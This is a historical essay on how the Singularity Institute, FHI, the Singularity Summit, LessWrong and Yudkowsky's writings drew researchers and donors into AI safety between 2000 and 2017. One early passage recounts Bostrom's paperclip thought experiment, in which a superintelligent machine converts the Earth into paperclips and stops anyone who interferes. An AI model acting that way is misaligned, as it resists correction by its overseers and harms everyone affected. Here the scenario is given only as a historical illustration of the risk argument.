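# How early conferences, press coverage and online communities brought people and money into AI safety

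## AI safety in the mid-2000s and the ways people could enter it

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. The people who began it in the early 2000s were thinking of systems more capable than humans, and they most feared existential harm, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2005 the two organisations with the strongest interest in the subject had fewer than ten staff between them, several of whom worked mostly on other things. By 2017 a single grant to the laboratory OpenAI was worth $30 million, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology on a public wiki. Between those years, researchers and donors came to the field through public conferences, newspaper stories, blogs and, later, invitation-only meetings. Some of the publicity was lurid, and it is hard to establish whether that helped or hurt.

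### The worry in plain words

The argument goes back at least to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) treats as the source of much that followed. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

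*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gave a lasting illustration of how a machine could endanger people without hating them. In the example, a machine far more intelligent than people is told to make as many paperclips as it can. It could make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and it would have a reason to stop anyone who interfered, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for less does not obviously help. A machine told to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely could never be quite certain of its count, so it would have a reason to keep counting, using the whole planet as counting equipment if necessary. The danger arises because the machine's makers stated its goal badly and it is capable enough to keep pursuing that goal past the point where they could step in.

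In 2005, nobody had a system they could use to test ideas about AI safety. Burden and colleagues describe the thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative and say that work in the 2000s turned toward decision theory. Experiments became common only after 2014.

### Who was working on it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins met on the Extropians' email list, a gathering place for transhumanists, who want to improve human beings through technology. In July 2000 they and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Singularity is a supposed future point when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes very fast. The Institute's stated purpose, according to tax returns quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".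 "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that acts for humanity's benefit.

The Singularity Institute's founders meant to build AI themselves, and persuading other people came second. In April 2001, when the Institute became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky (2001) told followers of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, that the Singularity Institute was "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Yudkowsky's *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) announced the news to the Extropians and included a link for donations.

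Donations to the Institute were small. In the first issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, the new executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), asked for $10,000 in matching funds toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. He also thanked the donors of March and April by name. They had given $8,600, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Five more people were giving a combined $280 a month. At the end of 2004 the Institute held about $32,000, according to the tax returns Brandon Reinhart reviewed for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Institute's Wikipedia article from that November. The article also lists a staff of four: Emerson, an advocacy director and two researchers.

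The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University. In 2005 James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a small portion of it to set up FHI, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. According to *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, talk of existential risk and transhumanism won Martin over. The university set FHI up for only three years. Its early staff consisted of the director and three salaried researchers, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a memoir by Sandberg (2024), who was one of its researchers. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg writes that they had talked about AI risk for years, but it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". It became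 one only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and the AI chapter grew beyond what he had planned. Burden and colleagues write that FHI focused on advanced AI from its founding, but Sandberg's account is probably more reliable because he was there. If he is right, the Singularity Institute was the only one of the two whose main work in 2005 was AI.

A few independent writers worked outside both organisations. Bill Hibbard, who wrote from a University of Wisconsin address, published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard 2003) attacked the Institute's guidelines because they ignored the politics of making safe AI. *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard 2006) continued his argument with Yudkowsky in an e-mail copied to the Institute's SL4 list, the Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association and a list for researchers in general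 AI. The discussion took place largely within these groups. The legal scholar Richard Posner was the exception. His *Catastrophe* (2004) discussed the risk at some length and apparently owed nothing to Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

The overlap with transhumanism extended beyond mailing lists to organizations and donors. Bostrom chaired the World Transhumanist Association and joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in October 2004. The Institute sponsored the Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and its donors were mainly transhumanists and futurists. These ties gave the Institute an audience that already accepted that machines might one day outthink people, but that audience was narrow and included few established AI researchers.

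### Why recruitment was hard

A student who found the argument convincing in 2005 had no obvious way to work on it. Universities offered no degree in the subject, no journal specialised in it, and there were almost no jobs. Emerson called the search for developers a "top priority" in 2004, when the Singularity Institute's planned AI project had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Grants were also hard to get. Academic funders, Sandberg writes, prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. Its staff took on less relevant work to pay the bills. FHI could not hire freely because outside faculty sat on its appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work ordinary academics would understand. The Singularity Institute could hire without such panels, but its academic standing suffered as a result. In a 2011 LessWrong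 discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, even a sympathetic commenter granted that it had no PhDs on staff and was poorly integrated with academia.

Most AI researchers, meanwhile, thought the question premature. In July 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years of AI, and an informal poll there asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), 41% answered "More than 50 years" and another 41% "Never". The poll is weak evidence, because nobody recorded how many people answered, many of them were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Still, *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006), a British newspaper's report from the same conference, similarly said that developers "still have far to go".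 A poll in h+ Magazine (2010) found that a majority expected human-level AI fairly soon, but its respondents specialised in pursuing human-level AI, and people seldom specialise in a goal they expect never to reach.

A researcher in 2005 could accept every step of the paperclip story and still think it was too early to work on the problem, because no such machine was in prospect and there was nothing to experiment on. Better arguments about goals would not have done much to change that person's mind, but evidence of faster progress might have, as might seeing respected colleagues take an interest.

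### Four steps into the field

Recruitment is easier to understand as a series of steps: hearing of the idea, taking it seriously, meeting others who do, and getting paid to work on it or, for donors, starting to fund it. People did not always take these steps in order, and a route that worked well for one step could be useless for the next.

Newspapers and magazines could take enormous numbers of people through the first step, hearing about the idea, but had little to offer after that. The Singularity Summit, the public conference that the Institute ran from 2006, could serve both the first step and the third, meeting other people. Reinhart guessed that its attendees got at least as much from meeting one another as from the talks. People usually needed a longer explanation than a news story to take the idea seriously, and blogs and books could provide it. Blogs where readers could reply,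 especially LessWrong, also let people meet. Few established AI researchers were going to spend months on an amateur's blog, so they were more likely to enter through a closed meeting where their peers were already discussing the subject. The last step depended on donors and, in time, on companies.

Volunteering could lead from meeting people in the field to a paid job. Michael Anissimov volunteered for the Institute for two years, became its part-time advocacy director in April 2004, and went full-time in August 2005 after moving to California. Even at the end of the decade, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered room, board and, where needed, airfare, "but no other stipend".

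Some people also took an interest in AI risk or took part in the Summit without endorsing the Institute. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) published a post whose writer saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI, thought it a shame that "many laugh off such discussion", and planned to attend that year's Summit, but did not think the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, and the notes are on the website of Open Philanthropy (2011), the grantmaker that later grew out of GiveWell. GiveWell told the staff that many impressive people had a loose connection to the Institute, such as speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission. The staff responded by naming two donors, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

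### Hopeful and fearful sensation

Sensational framing here means leading with catastrophe, immortality, film imagery or celebrity instead of argument. Early coverage of AI safety came in two kinds, which attracted and repelled different people.

Hopeful writers on the Singularity promised abundance and the end of disease, or of death. The best known was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dated the Singularity to 2045 and expected 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century. The Institute's own material was often hopeful too. Emerson's bulletin raised the prospect of easier treatments for Alzheimer's and AIDS, and in 2005 the Institute gave a presentation at a life-extension conference run by a group called the Immortality Institute. The bulletin also gave advice on how to accelerate the Singularity, so its optimism was more than marketing. Such claims hurt the idea's credibility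 with the astronomer Martin Rees, who put Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. Rees took catastrophic risks seriously, and made the comparison in *Our Final Century*, a book about threats to civilisation.

Fearful press coverage drew on killer robots. Fox News ran its story on the 2007 Summit, a weekend gathering of "futurists", under the headline "Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans". Fear was closer to the actual argument than immortality was, but that argument's paperclip machine isn't hostile like the robots in films. Readers who found hostile robots silly could easily conclude that there was nothing else to consider.

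In July 2004 the Institute launched a website criticising Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, timed to the release of the Hollywood film *I, Robot* to draw attention. The Institute argued that simple rules would not make an AI moral. Slashdot, a popular technology site, linked to the website.

### What the evidence can show

Attendance figures show roughly how many people a conference reached, but not what they did next; those for the Summit are estimates from the Singularity Institute's tax returns. An organisation's own reviews show what its staff thought they had achieved, and its accounts show what they spent. Outsiders can check the accounts of the Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, because MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to a return for every year from 2000 to 2022. Surveys show what share of people now in the field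 credit a given route, though they miss everyone whom that route put off. Interviews can show why one person changed course, but they depend on memory. Asterisk's writer admits that "the details are hazy" about the dinner at which Bostrom supposedly sat next to Martin. Citation counts show whether scholars took notice, but not why, and they depend on the search term. Timelines' yearly Google Scholar figures for the Institute are close to zero before 2009, but they come from a search for a name that the Institute did not yet have.

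### Dates, 2000 to 2017

Most of these dates follow the two Timelines chronologies.

- **27 July 2000:** Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **13 May 2006:** The first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford University.
- **November 2006:** The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky also writes.
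- **February 2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well.
- **11 May 2012:** GiveWell's co-executive director publishes a long critique of the Institute, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.
- **30 January 2013:** The Institute, having sold the Summit, becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes the bestseller *Superintelligence*.
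- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area, and the research paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears.
- **Early 2017:** The Future of Life Institute holds a second conference, at Asilomar in California.

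## The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Institute first tried to reach a large audience of strangers with the Singularity Summit, a free conference at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, led the work with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. The summit took place every year until 2012, twice in New York and otherwise in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Institute sold it at the end of that year.

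### Stanford, 13 May 2006

The Institute was a small charity with little academic standing, so it helped to have Stanford's name on the event. The university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches the relationships between people and computers, hosted it. The co-sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a biotechnology company and Stanford's student transhumanists, according to the press release Yudkowsky sent to the SL4 list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006). The one-day event cost $110,000, all paid by the Institute and sponsors, according to a comment under *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky's post announcing the third Summit. That was more than three times what the Institute had held at the end of 2004.

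Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. The writer Bill McKibben, whose views were furthest from Kurzweil's, appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D image and told the audience to aim at living instead of living forever. Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke too, as did the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. The organisers advertised questions for nine of the speakers, including how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit (Yudkowsky) and whether superintelligence would help to reduce other existential risks, such as war fought with nanotechnology (Bostrom).

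Three days before the event, Bill Hibbard, the Institute's critic in Wisconsin, complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies altogether. Kurzweil favoured rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but expected a greater intelligence to get round any rules for AI. Yudkowsky, as Hibbard read him, had only contempt for regulation and hoped to build a friendly AI before governments could react. Hibbard wanted regulation backed by a broad public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, and treaties to cover intelligent weapons. He thought the sociologist James Hughes was the obvious person to make the case, and he also suggested the Dalai Lama. A correspondent told him to send in questions instead, and he sent two messages.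 Hughes spoke the following year, though Hibbard's letter may have had nothing to do with it.

The gap affected recruitment as well as balance, because someone who left the auditorium worried about AI had no campaign to join. A week later LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, similarly complained that the speakers worked in isolation, lacked a common vocabulary and preferred theory to action. The blogger wanted an organisation that would set out an agenda, define its audience and give people ways to get involved. The Institute was already supposed to be something like that, which suggests it had not introduced itself well.

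Other listeners were interested but not won over. One science blogger went to Stanford intending to write about the day. Two months later, Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006) admitted that the blogger had found little useful to say. The blogger's favourite point was Hofstadter's, that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The post also reported that Drexler had looked bored and had not come back after lunch, and that Thrun had talked mostly about his laboratory's self-driving car. The blogger felt there was not much "science" in the ideas but still found them irresistibly interesting. In terms of the steps into the field, the blogger had heard of the idea and wanted to hear more, but a day of talks had not persuaded them to take it seriously.

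The audience may have sided with the critics. *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, quotes a live blogger who said the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views". The roundup nonetheless contains an early defence of sensational framing. The argument is that if advocates publicly take the most outrageous position they can defend, milder positions will start to look reasonable, and that the Summit was a good way to draw attention to an outrageous position they had already taken. The applause does not refute this, because the approach could fail to win over an audience in one afternoon and still work over a decade. It does show that free tickets and a friendly venue were not enough to fill the hall with believers.

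The best estimate of attendance at the Stanford summit is about 1,800 people, which puts the cost of the day at roughly $60 a head. *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an event listing by michaelroyames (2006), put the seating at around 1,800, and according to a comment there, the organisers had offered places to the first 200 people on the waiting list who replied. On the day of the summit, Kurzweil's publicist blogged that it had filled more than 1,800 seats and left another 1,000 people waiting, in a post that Fight Aging! quotes. She was working for the event and nobody seems to have made an independent count, but her number fits the size of the room.

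### San Francisco, San Jose and New York

In 2007 the Summit moved to San Francisco, and the programme shifted further toward people who built AI systems or robots. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, which covers the recorded talks from all seven years, lists Peter Norvig, Rodney Brooks and Barney Pell among the 2007 speakers. Yudkowsky spoke on "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and Stephen Omohundro spoke on self-improving AI.

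The 2008 Summit, subtitled "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership", consisted of many short talks on a single Saturday in October at a small theatre in San Jose. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008) reports the talks in detail. Intel's chief technology officer expected computer chips to keep improving at their historic rate until at least 2020. Dharmendra Modha of IBM said his laboratory had simulated a whole rat brain at a tenth of its natural speed and would simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018. An economist predicted that people who believed in the Singularity would avoid dangerous activities, long-term investments and foreign-language courses. The one sceptic Wood describes, science journalist John Horgan, listed fields that had stalled, such as nuclear fusion and gene therapy, and told believers that their rhetoric suited religion better than science.

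Horgan objected that progress would be slow. Wood's long account doesn't mention the danger of a powerful machine with badly chosen goals, which the Institute existed to address. Wood went home convinced that within a few years a business plan with no section on the Singularity would look incompetent. The day had a strong effect on Wood, but not one that would lead anyone to work on AI safety. Modha (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, thought the highlight was the opening conversation between the novelist Vernor Vinge and a television journalist.

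The Institute took the Summit to a third city, New York, in October 2009 and again in 2011. In 2009 it opened the programme with its own argument, in a talk by Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, on shaping the intelligence explosion. A sceptical writer blogging live for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, called it a fairly standard speech about promise and peril, with more promise than peril. In a summary that evening, the same writer found most of the talks dry, technical and too short for their detail (The New Atlantis, 2009).

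After that the range of subjects widened. The 2010 programme included talks on a mouse that regenerates tissue and on the future of energy, and one by the magician and sceptic James Randi. The speakers in 2011 included the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings and a Russian whose project aimed to achieve immortality by 2045. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman appeared in 2012.

How the organisers chose these people has to be inferred from the programmes. Kurzweil appeared at every Summit, while Yudkowsky is missing from the speaker lists for 2008 and 2012. Some speakers had ties to the sponsors. The partners in 2008 included Kurzweil's website and the X Prize Foundation, whose head, Peter Diamandis, gave a talk. The organisers seem to have welcomed well-known people with a book or a company, whether or not they had a view on AI risk. This probably helped to sell tickets, and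 it helps to explain why GiveWell found so few endorsements of the Institute among the speakers.

### The share of talks about AI risk

MIRI's list makes a rough count possible. Leaving out introductions, panels, debates and interviews, it has 62 talks for 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2012. Going by titles, and by the advertised questions for 2006, four of these were plainly about the dangers of advanced AI or how to make it safe:

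- Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's talks in 2006, out of eleven that year
- none of the thirteen in 2008
- Yudkowsky's on open problems in friendly AI in 2011, out of twenty-three
- a talk on the Singularity's "promise and peril" by Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, in 2012, out of fifteen

That is about 6%. A generous count, including any title that hints advanced machines might cause trouble or need steering, gives eleven talks, or 18%, six of them from 2006. Titles are a poor guide to what a speaker said, and the list omits at least one talk, on DNA, which the New Atlantis writer heard in 2009. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion that AI risk was a small part of the program. Someone who paid for a weekend in the later years could expect to hear one or two talks about it among fifteen or more about other things.

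This makes it hard to treat the Summit as direct outreach, meaning an event that presented the case about AI risk to its audience. The Stanford event came closest. By the end, the Summit was mostly a conference about technology and the future where people could also learn about the Institute.

### Attendance, tickets and accounts

Attendance figures for the later years are scarce. The best single report is Myers (2009), *Machine Intelligence*, in Forbes, which counted more than 800 people at the 92nd Street Y in New York and listed a weekend ticket at $498. MIRI's page gives regular attendance as "over 800", while the notice for a talk by Institute staff visiting IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, in December 2012 gave it as about 1,000. In *SIAI—An Examination*, Brandon Reinhart plotted estimates from the Institute's tax returns and added that the 2010 Summit was "purported to be" the largest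 so far. That claim cannot be right unless more than 1,800 people came in 2010, which nobody reported.

| Year | Place | Attendance | Ticket price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | About 1,800 | Free | Seating: michaelroyames. Full house: Fight Aging!. Price: Yudkowsky |
| 2007 | San Francisco | No figure | Price unknown; sales of about $50,000 | *Singularity Summit 2008* |
| 2008 | San Jose | No figure; smaller than 2009 | Paid, price unknown | Place and charge: *Singularity Summit 2008*. Size: *SIAI* |
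| 2009 | New York | More than 800 | $498 for the weekend | Myers |
| 2010 | San Francisco Bay Area | No figure | No figure | Place: MIRI |
| 2011 | New York | No figure | No figure | Place: MIRI |
| 2012 | San Francisco Bay Area | No figure for the year; usually "about 1,000" | No figure | Place: MIRI. Attendance: IDSIA |

The Summit was probably free for only its first year. Reinhart writes that it was free until 2008, but the commenter under Yudkowsky's post reported $50,000 in ticket sales for the 2007 event, and Reinhart's own reading of the accounts is that income from the Summit began in 2007. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577 according to the tax return, so tickets would have covered about half. The commenter thought the true cost was higher.

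Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that the Summits had been "media successes" but not fundraising successes. In response, the Institute treated ticket payments as donations that year. Two donors, one of them Thiel, would add two dollars for every dollar an attendee paid.

Tickets for the 2009 Summit could have brought in at most $398,400, if 800 people had each paid $498 for the weekend. The Institute almost certainly took in much less. Its receipts from all sources that year were $631,794, according to a figure its chief operating officer sent to GiveWell, and Reinhart found that a few big donors supplied most of its revenue over the years. Ticket sales of nearly $400,000 would have left little room for their gifts. Reinhart also dates the Summit's first surplus to 2010, so the 2009 event did not make money.

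In February 2011 the Institute's staff told GiveWell that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". In his notes, which he published as rough estimates, Karnofsky listed annual salaries of about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, $50,000 for the chief operating officer and $36,000 for Salamon. These salaries came to $226,000 out of total spending of about $500,000, so a slight surplus from the Summit would have covered little of the Institute's spending. For comparison, the Institute reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than the recorded cost of the entire 2007 Summit.

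Reinhart took a more favourable view. He argued that because sponsors and registrations now covered the costs, any donor or supporter the conference produced came "effectively free". This is reasonable if only cash is counted, but he wrote before seeing the 2010 tax return, so the surplus he reported and the one in GiveWell's notes may both be based on what the Institute's staff said. Neither account makes clear whether the surplus remained after deducting the cost of the time that Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, spent organising the Summit.

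The Institute's visiting fellows programme, which was smaller, did about as well financially. It brought in a handful of people to live and work with the staff for a few months, and cost about $15,000 a month. The staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

### Who came, and what they did next

The audience, which applauded Kurzweil wildly, was a mix of computer scientists and people from other fields. Over lunch in New York, the New Atlantis writer talked with a British cabin maker. Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. An insurance agent asked a speaker on robotic cars what would happen to collision insurance.

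The established AI researchers at the Summit were mainly speakers. Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity: "We don't think about it." Rabkin was only one student, and Myers had gone looking for a sceptic, but the Summit had by then taken place three times within easy reach of Berkeley. Reinhart hoped that favourable coverage would make the ideas less shocking, so that experts who feared ridicule would feel able to help. If this was happening by 2009, it had not yet affected the people Rabkin worked with.

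The fullest insider account of the Summit is Discover's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), by a genetics blogger who had known people in the movement for years. Some attendees skipped every talk and stayed in the lobby. One newcomer was disappointed that Ray Kurzweil had never heard of Bitcoin. The blogger told him to watch the exits when Kurzweil spoke, and many of the volunteers and VIPs did walk out. They had heard the talk before, and many of them did not share Kurzweil's views. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, stood in the lobby for much of the conference, patiently talking with whoever joined the circle around him.

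On this account, the fame of Kurzweil, who made sensational but hopeful predictions, filled seats, and newcomers learned what the Institute's own circle believed by talking to people outside the auditorium. This is a plausible way to recruit, and it would explain why the regulars cared so little about the content of the programme, but it depended on newcomers happening to meet the right people. The organisers advertised their hope that participants in 2008 would "leave inspired to create a better world", which gave them little idea of what to do. Those who wanted to do something could donate, volunteer or, from 2009, apply to become a visiting fellow.

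Evidence that the Summit brought any particular person into AI safety is hard to find. Several people who later mattered to the field spoke there, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of the AI company DeepMind, who both spoke in 2010; the physicist Max Tegmark, in 2011; and Chris Olah, later known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, in 2012. Their invitations show that the organisers already knew of them, but not what changed their minds. Institute staff were already naming Tallinn, who was so visible in 2012, as a donor in February 2011, months before his first Summit talk.

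Other people seem to have arrived by different routes. Karnofsky knew of the Institute from blogs and from talking to Vassar before he announced that he would attend in 2010, and he urged interested readers of GiveWell's blog to go too. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether his position had changed, he said he still endorsed everything in the original post, including its doubts about donating. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) introduced four new research associates, and none of their short biographies mentions the Summit. One of them, Hibbard, had been arguing with the Institute since before the first Summit. The same newsletter thanked a volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, for transcribing the 2012 talks, one of which had moved him to tears. Dickinson had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, an example of the indirect outreach that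 later seemed to recruit better.

The Summit may still have recruited people who can't be traced, since biographies rarely mention conferences and conversations in a lobby leave no record. But most of the people who can be traced had become interested elsewhere before they came, so the Summit helped more with the third step into the field, meeting others, than with the second, taking the idea seriously.

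### The sale and the turn away from outreach

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. Kurzweil, a co-founder of the Summit, was also co-founder and chancellor of the university, a teaching organisation at NASA's research park in Silicon Valley. The purchase included the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain, so the Institute had to find a new name. The Institute was to co-produce some later Summits. Neither organisation gave a price in its announcement. Singularity University planned to expand the conference to match its courses, which ranged from energy and medicine to entrepreneurship and design.

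The Institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a team working on friendly AI, separate from its daily budget. Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of movement-building, through the Summit, LessWrong and other projects, had produced a community large enough to supply qualified researchers, "if we can afford to hire them". He also observed that the meaning of the word "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The Institute had contributed to this change through seven years of Summit programmes.

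The following spring MIRI (2013), as the Institute had become, said it would put much less effort into public outreach. It credited past outreach, the Summit in particular, with bringing its mission to thousands of people and greatly enlarging its networks, but it was not clear that more of the same would add much. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge for the study of existential risk were also now doing outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI cited the press coverage of the Cambridge centre in November 2012 as an example. One story from that month, which the Institute had listed in its own newsletter, still put robots in the headline, "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk".

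MIRI's decision was about how best to spend additional money, and it published no count of the researchers or donors the Summit had brought in. Open Philanthropy, which later reviewed MIRI as a possible grant recipient, likewise says that MIRI spent several years mainly explaining the problem before it turned to technical research in 2013. MIRI expected a small research workshop to cost about $5,000, so the money spent on the Stanford Summit would have paid for 22 of them.

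It also changed whom MIRI was trying to reach. MIRI argued that anyone with the right training could take an interest in a clearly stated mathematical problem, whether or not they thought it mattered to the world. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had left a comment. Nobody had needed to persuade him about the Singularity first, but his comment was a sign of interest in the mathematics, and MIRI had no particular reason to think he shared its worry about AI.

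## Mailing lists, blogs and fan fiction as a route into the field

The Singularity Institute was recruiting online before it held its first conference, and it continued after it sold the Summit. The online route required far more effort than spending a Saturday at the Summit, because Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays took months to read and much of their material was not about AI.

### From SL4 to Harry Potter

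The earliest venue was SL4, an e-mail list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. Timelines dates its first message to 6 February 2000, nearly six months before the Institute was founded. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future people could discuss calmly. People who weren't interested in extreme technology had little reason to join.

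In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. This was an early plan for what the Institute later called indirect outreach, or spreading related ideas, such as rationality or effective altruism, to people who may later take up AI risk.

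The book seems to have turned into a blog. After Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, Yudkowsky used it to publish the long series of essays now known as the Sequences, which he finished in April 2009. The essays cover evidence, probability and common errors of judgement, among other subjects. Yudkowsky was trying to reduce "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a reader already believes and the conclusion. For instance, someone who assumes that any very intelligent being would also be kind has to give up that assumption before the paperclip story makes sense. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length on the blog over whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else.

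LessWrong opened in February 2009, starting with Yudkowsky's old posts. Readers could now write their own posts as well as comment. In its account of that year, the Institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said many of its visiting fellows had discovered the Institute there.

From February 2010 to March 2015, Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free fan fiction novel, chapter by chapter. In this version, Harry grows up with an adoptive father who is a scientist, and he tries to work out the rules of magic by experiment. Readers can enjoy the novel without being interested in AI.

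### Two readers who became directors

Luke Muehlhauser lost his evangelical Christian faith and started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, which criticised bad reasoning by atheists as often as by believers. He writes in *My Own Story*, part of Facing the Intelligence Explosion, that his interest in rationality led him to LessWrong around mid-2010. There he read I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, which "ran me over like a train". He spent a week looking for counterarguments and a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written, along with articles by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. He began writing for LessWrong, was accepted as a visiting fellow, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. He was a full-time employee by September 2011, when MIRI (2011) published an interview with him, and became executive director two months later.

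Some readers of Muehlhauser's atheism blog followed him. He imagines that they had thought the Singularity "pretty kooky" but trusted him enough to reconsider it. He also wrote an unkind version of his own story, in which a man who had lost one cosmic mission went looking for another, and admitted that parts of it were true.

Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, took longer to persuade. Since he was fourteen, he had wanted to redesign how societies govern themselves. In *On saving the world* (2014), he describes building a website to teach clearer thinking, partly so that people could follow his political ideas. While researching it, he kept finding LessWrong articles that made his points better than he had. He read the rest of the Sequences to learn how to think better, and it never occurred to him that their author might also have "some grand agenda".

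Yudkowsky's method made Soares pay attention. Soares had spent years failing to explain his own ideas, and he recognised that Yudkowsky was covering apparently irrelevant subjects so that readers would not reject the main idea out of hand. He also realised that learning about AI risk from Yudkowsky had biased him toward Yudkowsky's view of it. He spent many months reading and weighing the evidence before he came to agree with MIRI in July 2013.

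According to *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), he then started donating and, between August and December, studied mathematics for slightly under 500 hours alongside his job. He read seven textbooks, finished five of them and posted reviews online. MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December workshop, with the option of staying if things went well. He stayed, and helped another participant, Benja Fallenstein, find a result in mathematical logic. MIRI then made him a research associate, which a commenter explained was unpaid. He became a full-time researcher there in April 2014 and succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in June 2015.

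Both men were already running websites about clear thinking when they found LessWrong, and both were drawn to very large causes. The Institute gave them the argument they needed and a place to act on it. Their stories are also the ones most likely to survive, because both men rose to run the organisation. People who read the same essays, found them tiresome and stopped reading had no reason to write about it.

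Local meetings gave other readers company and encouragement, though neither account covers them in much detail. *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* lists people who helped keep its writer motivated, including Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon and two graduate students, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

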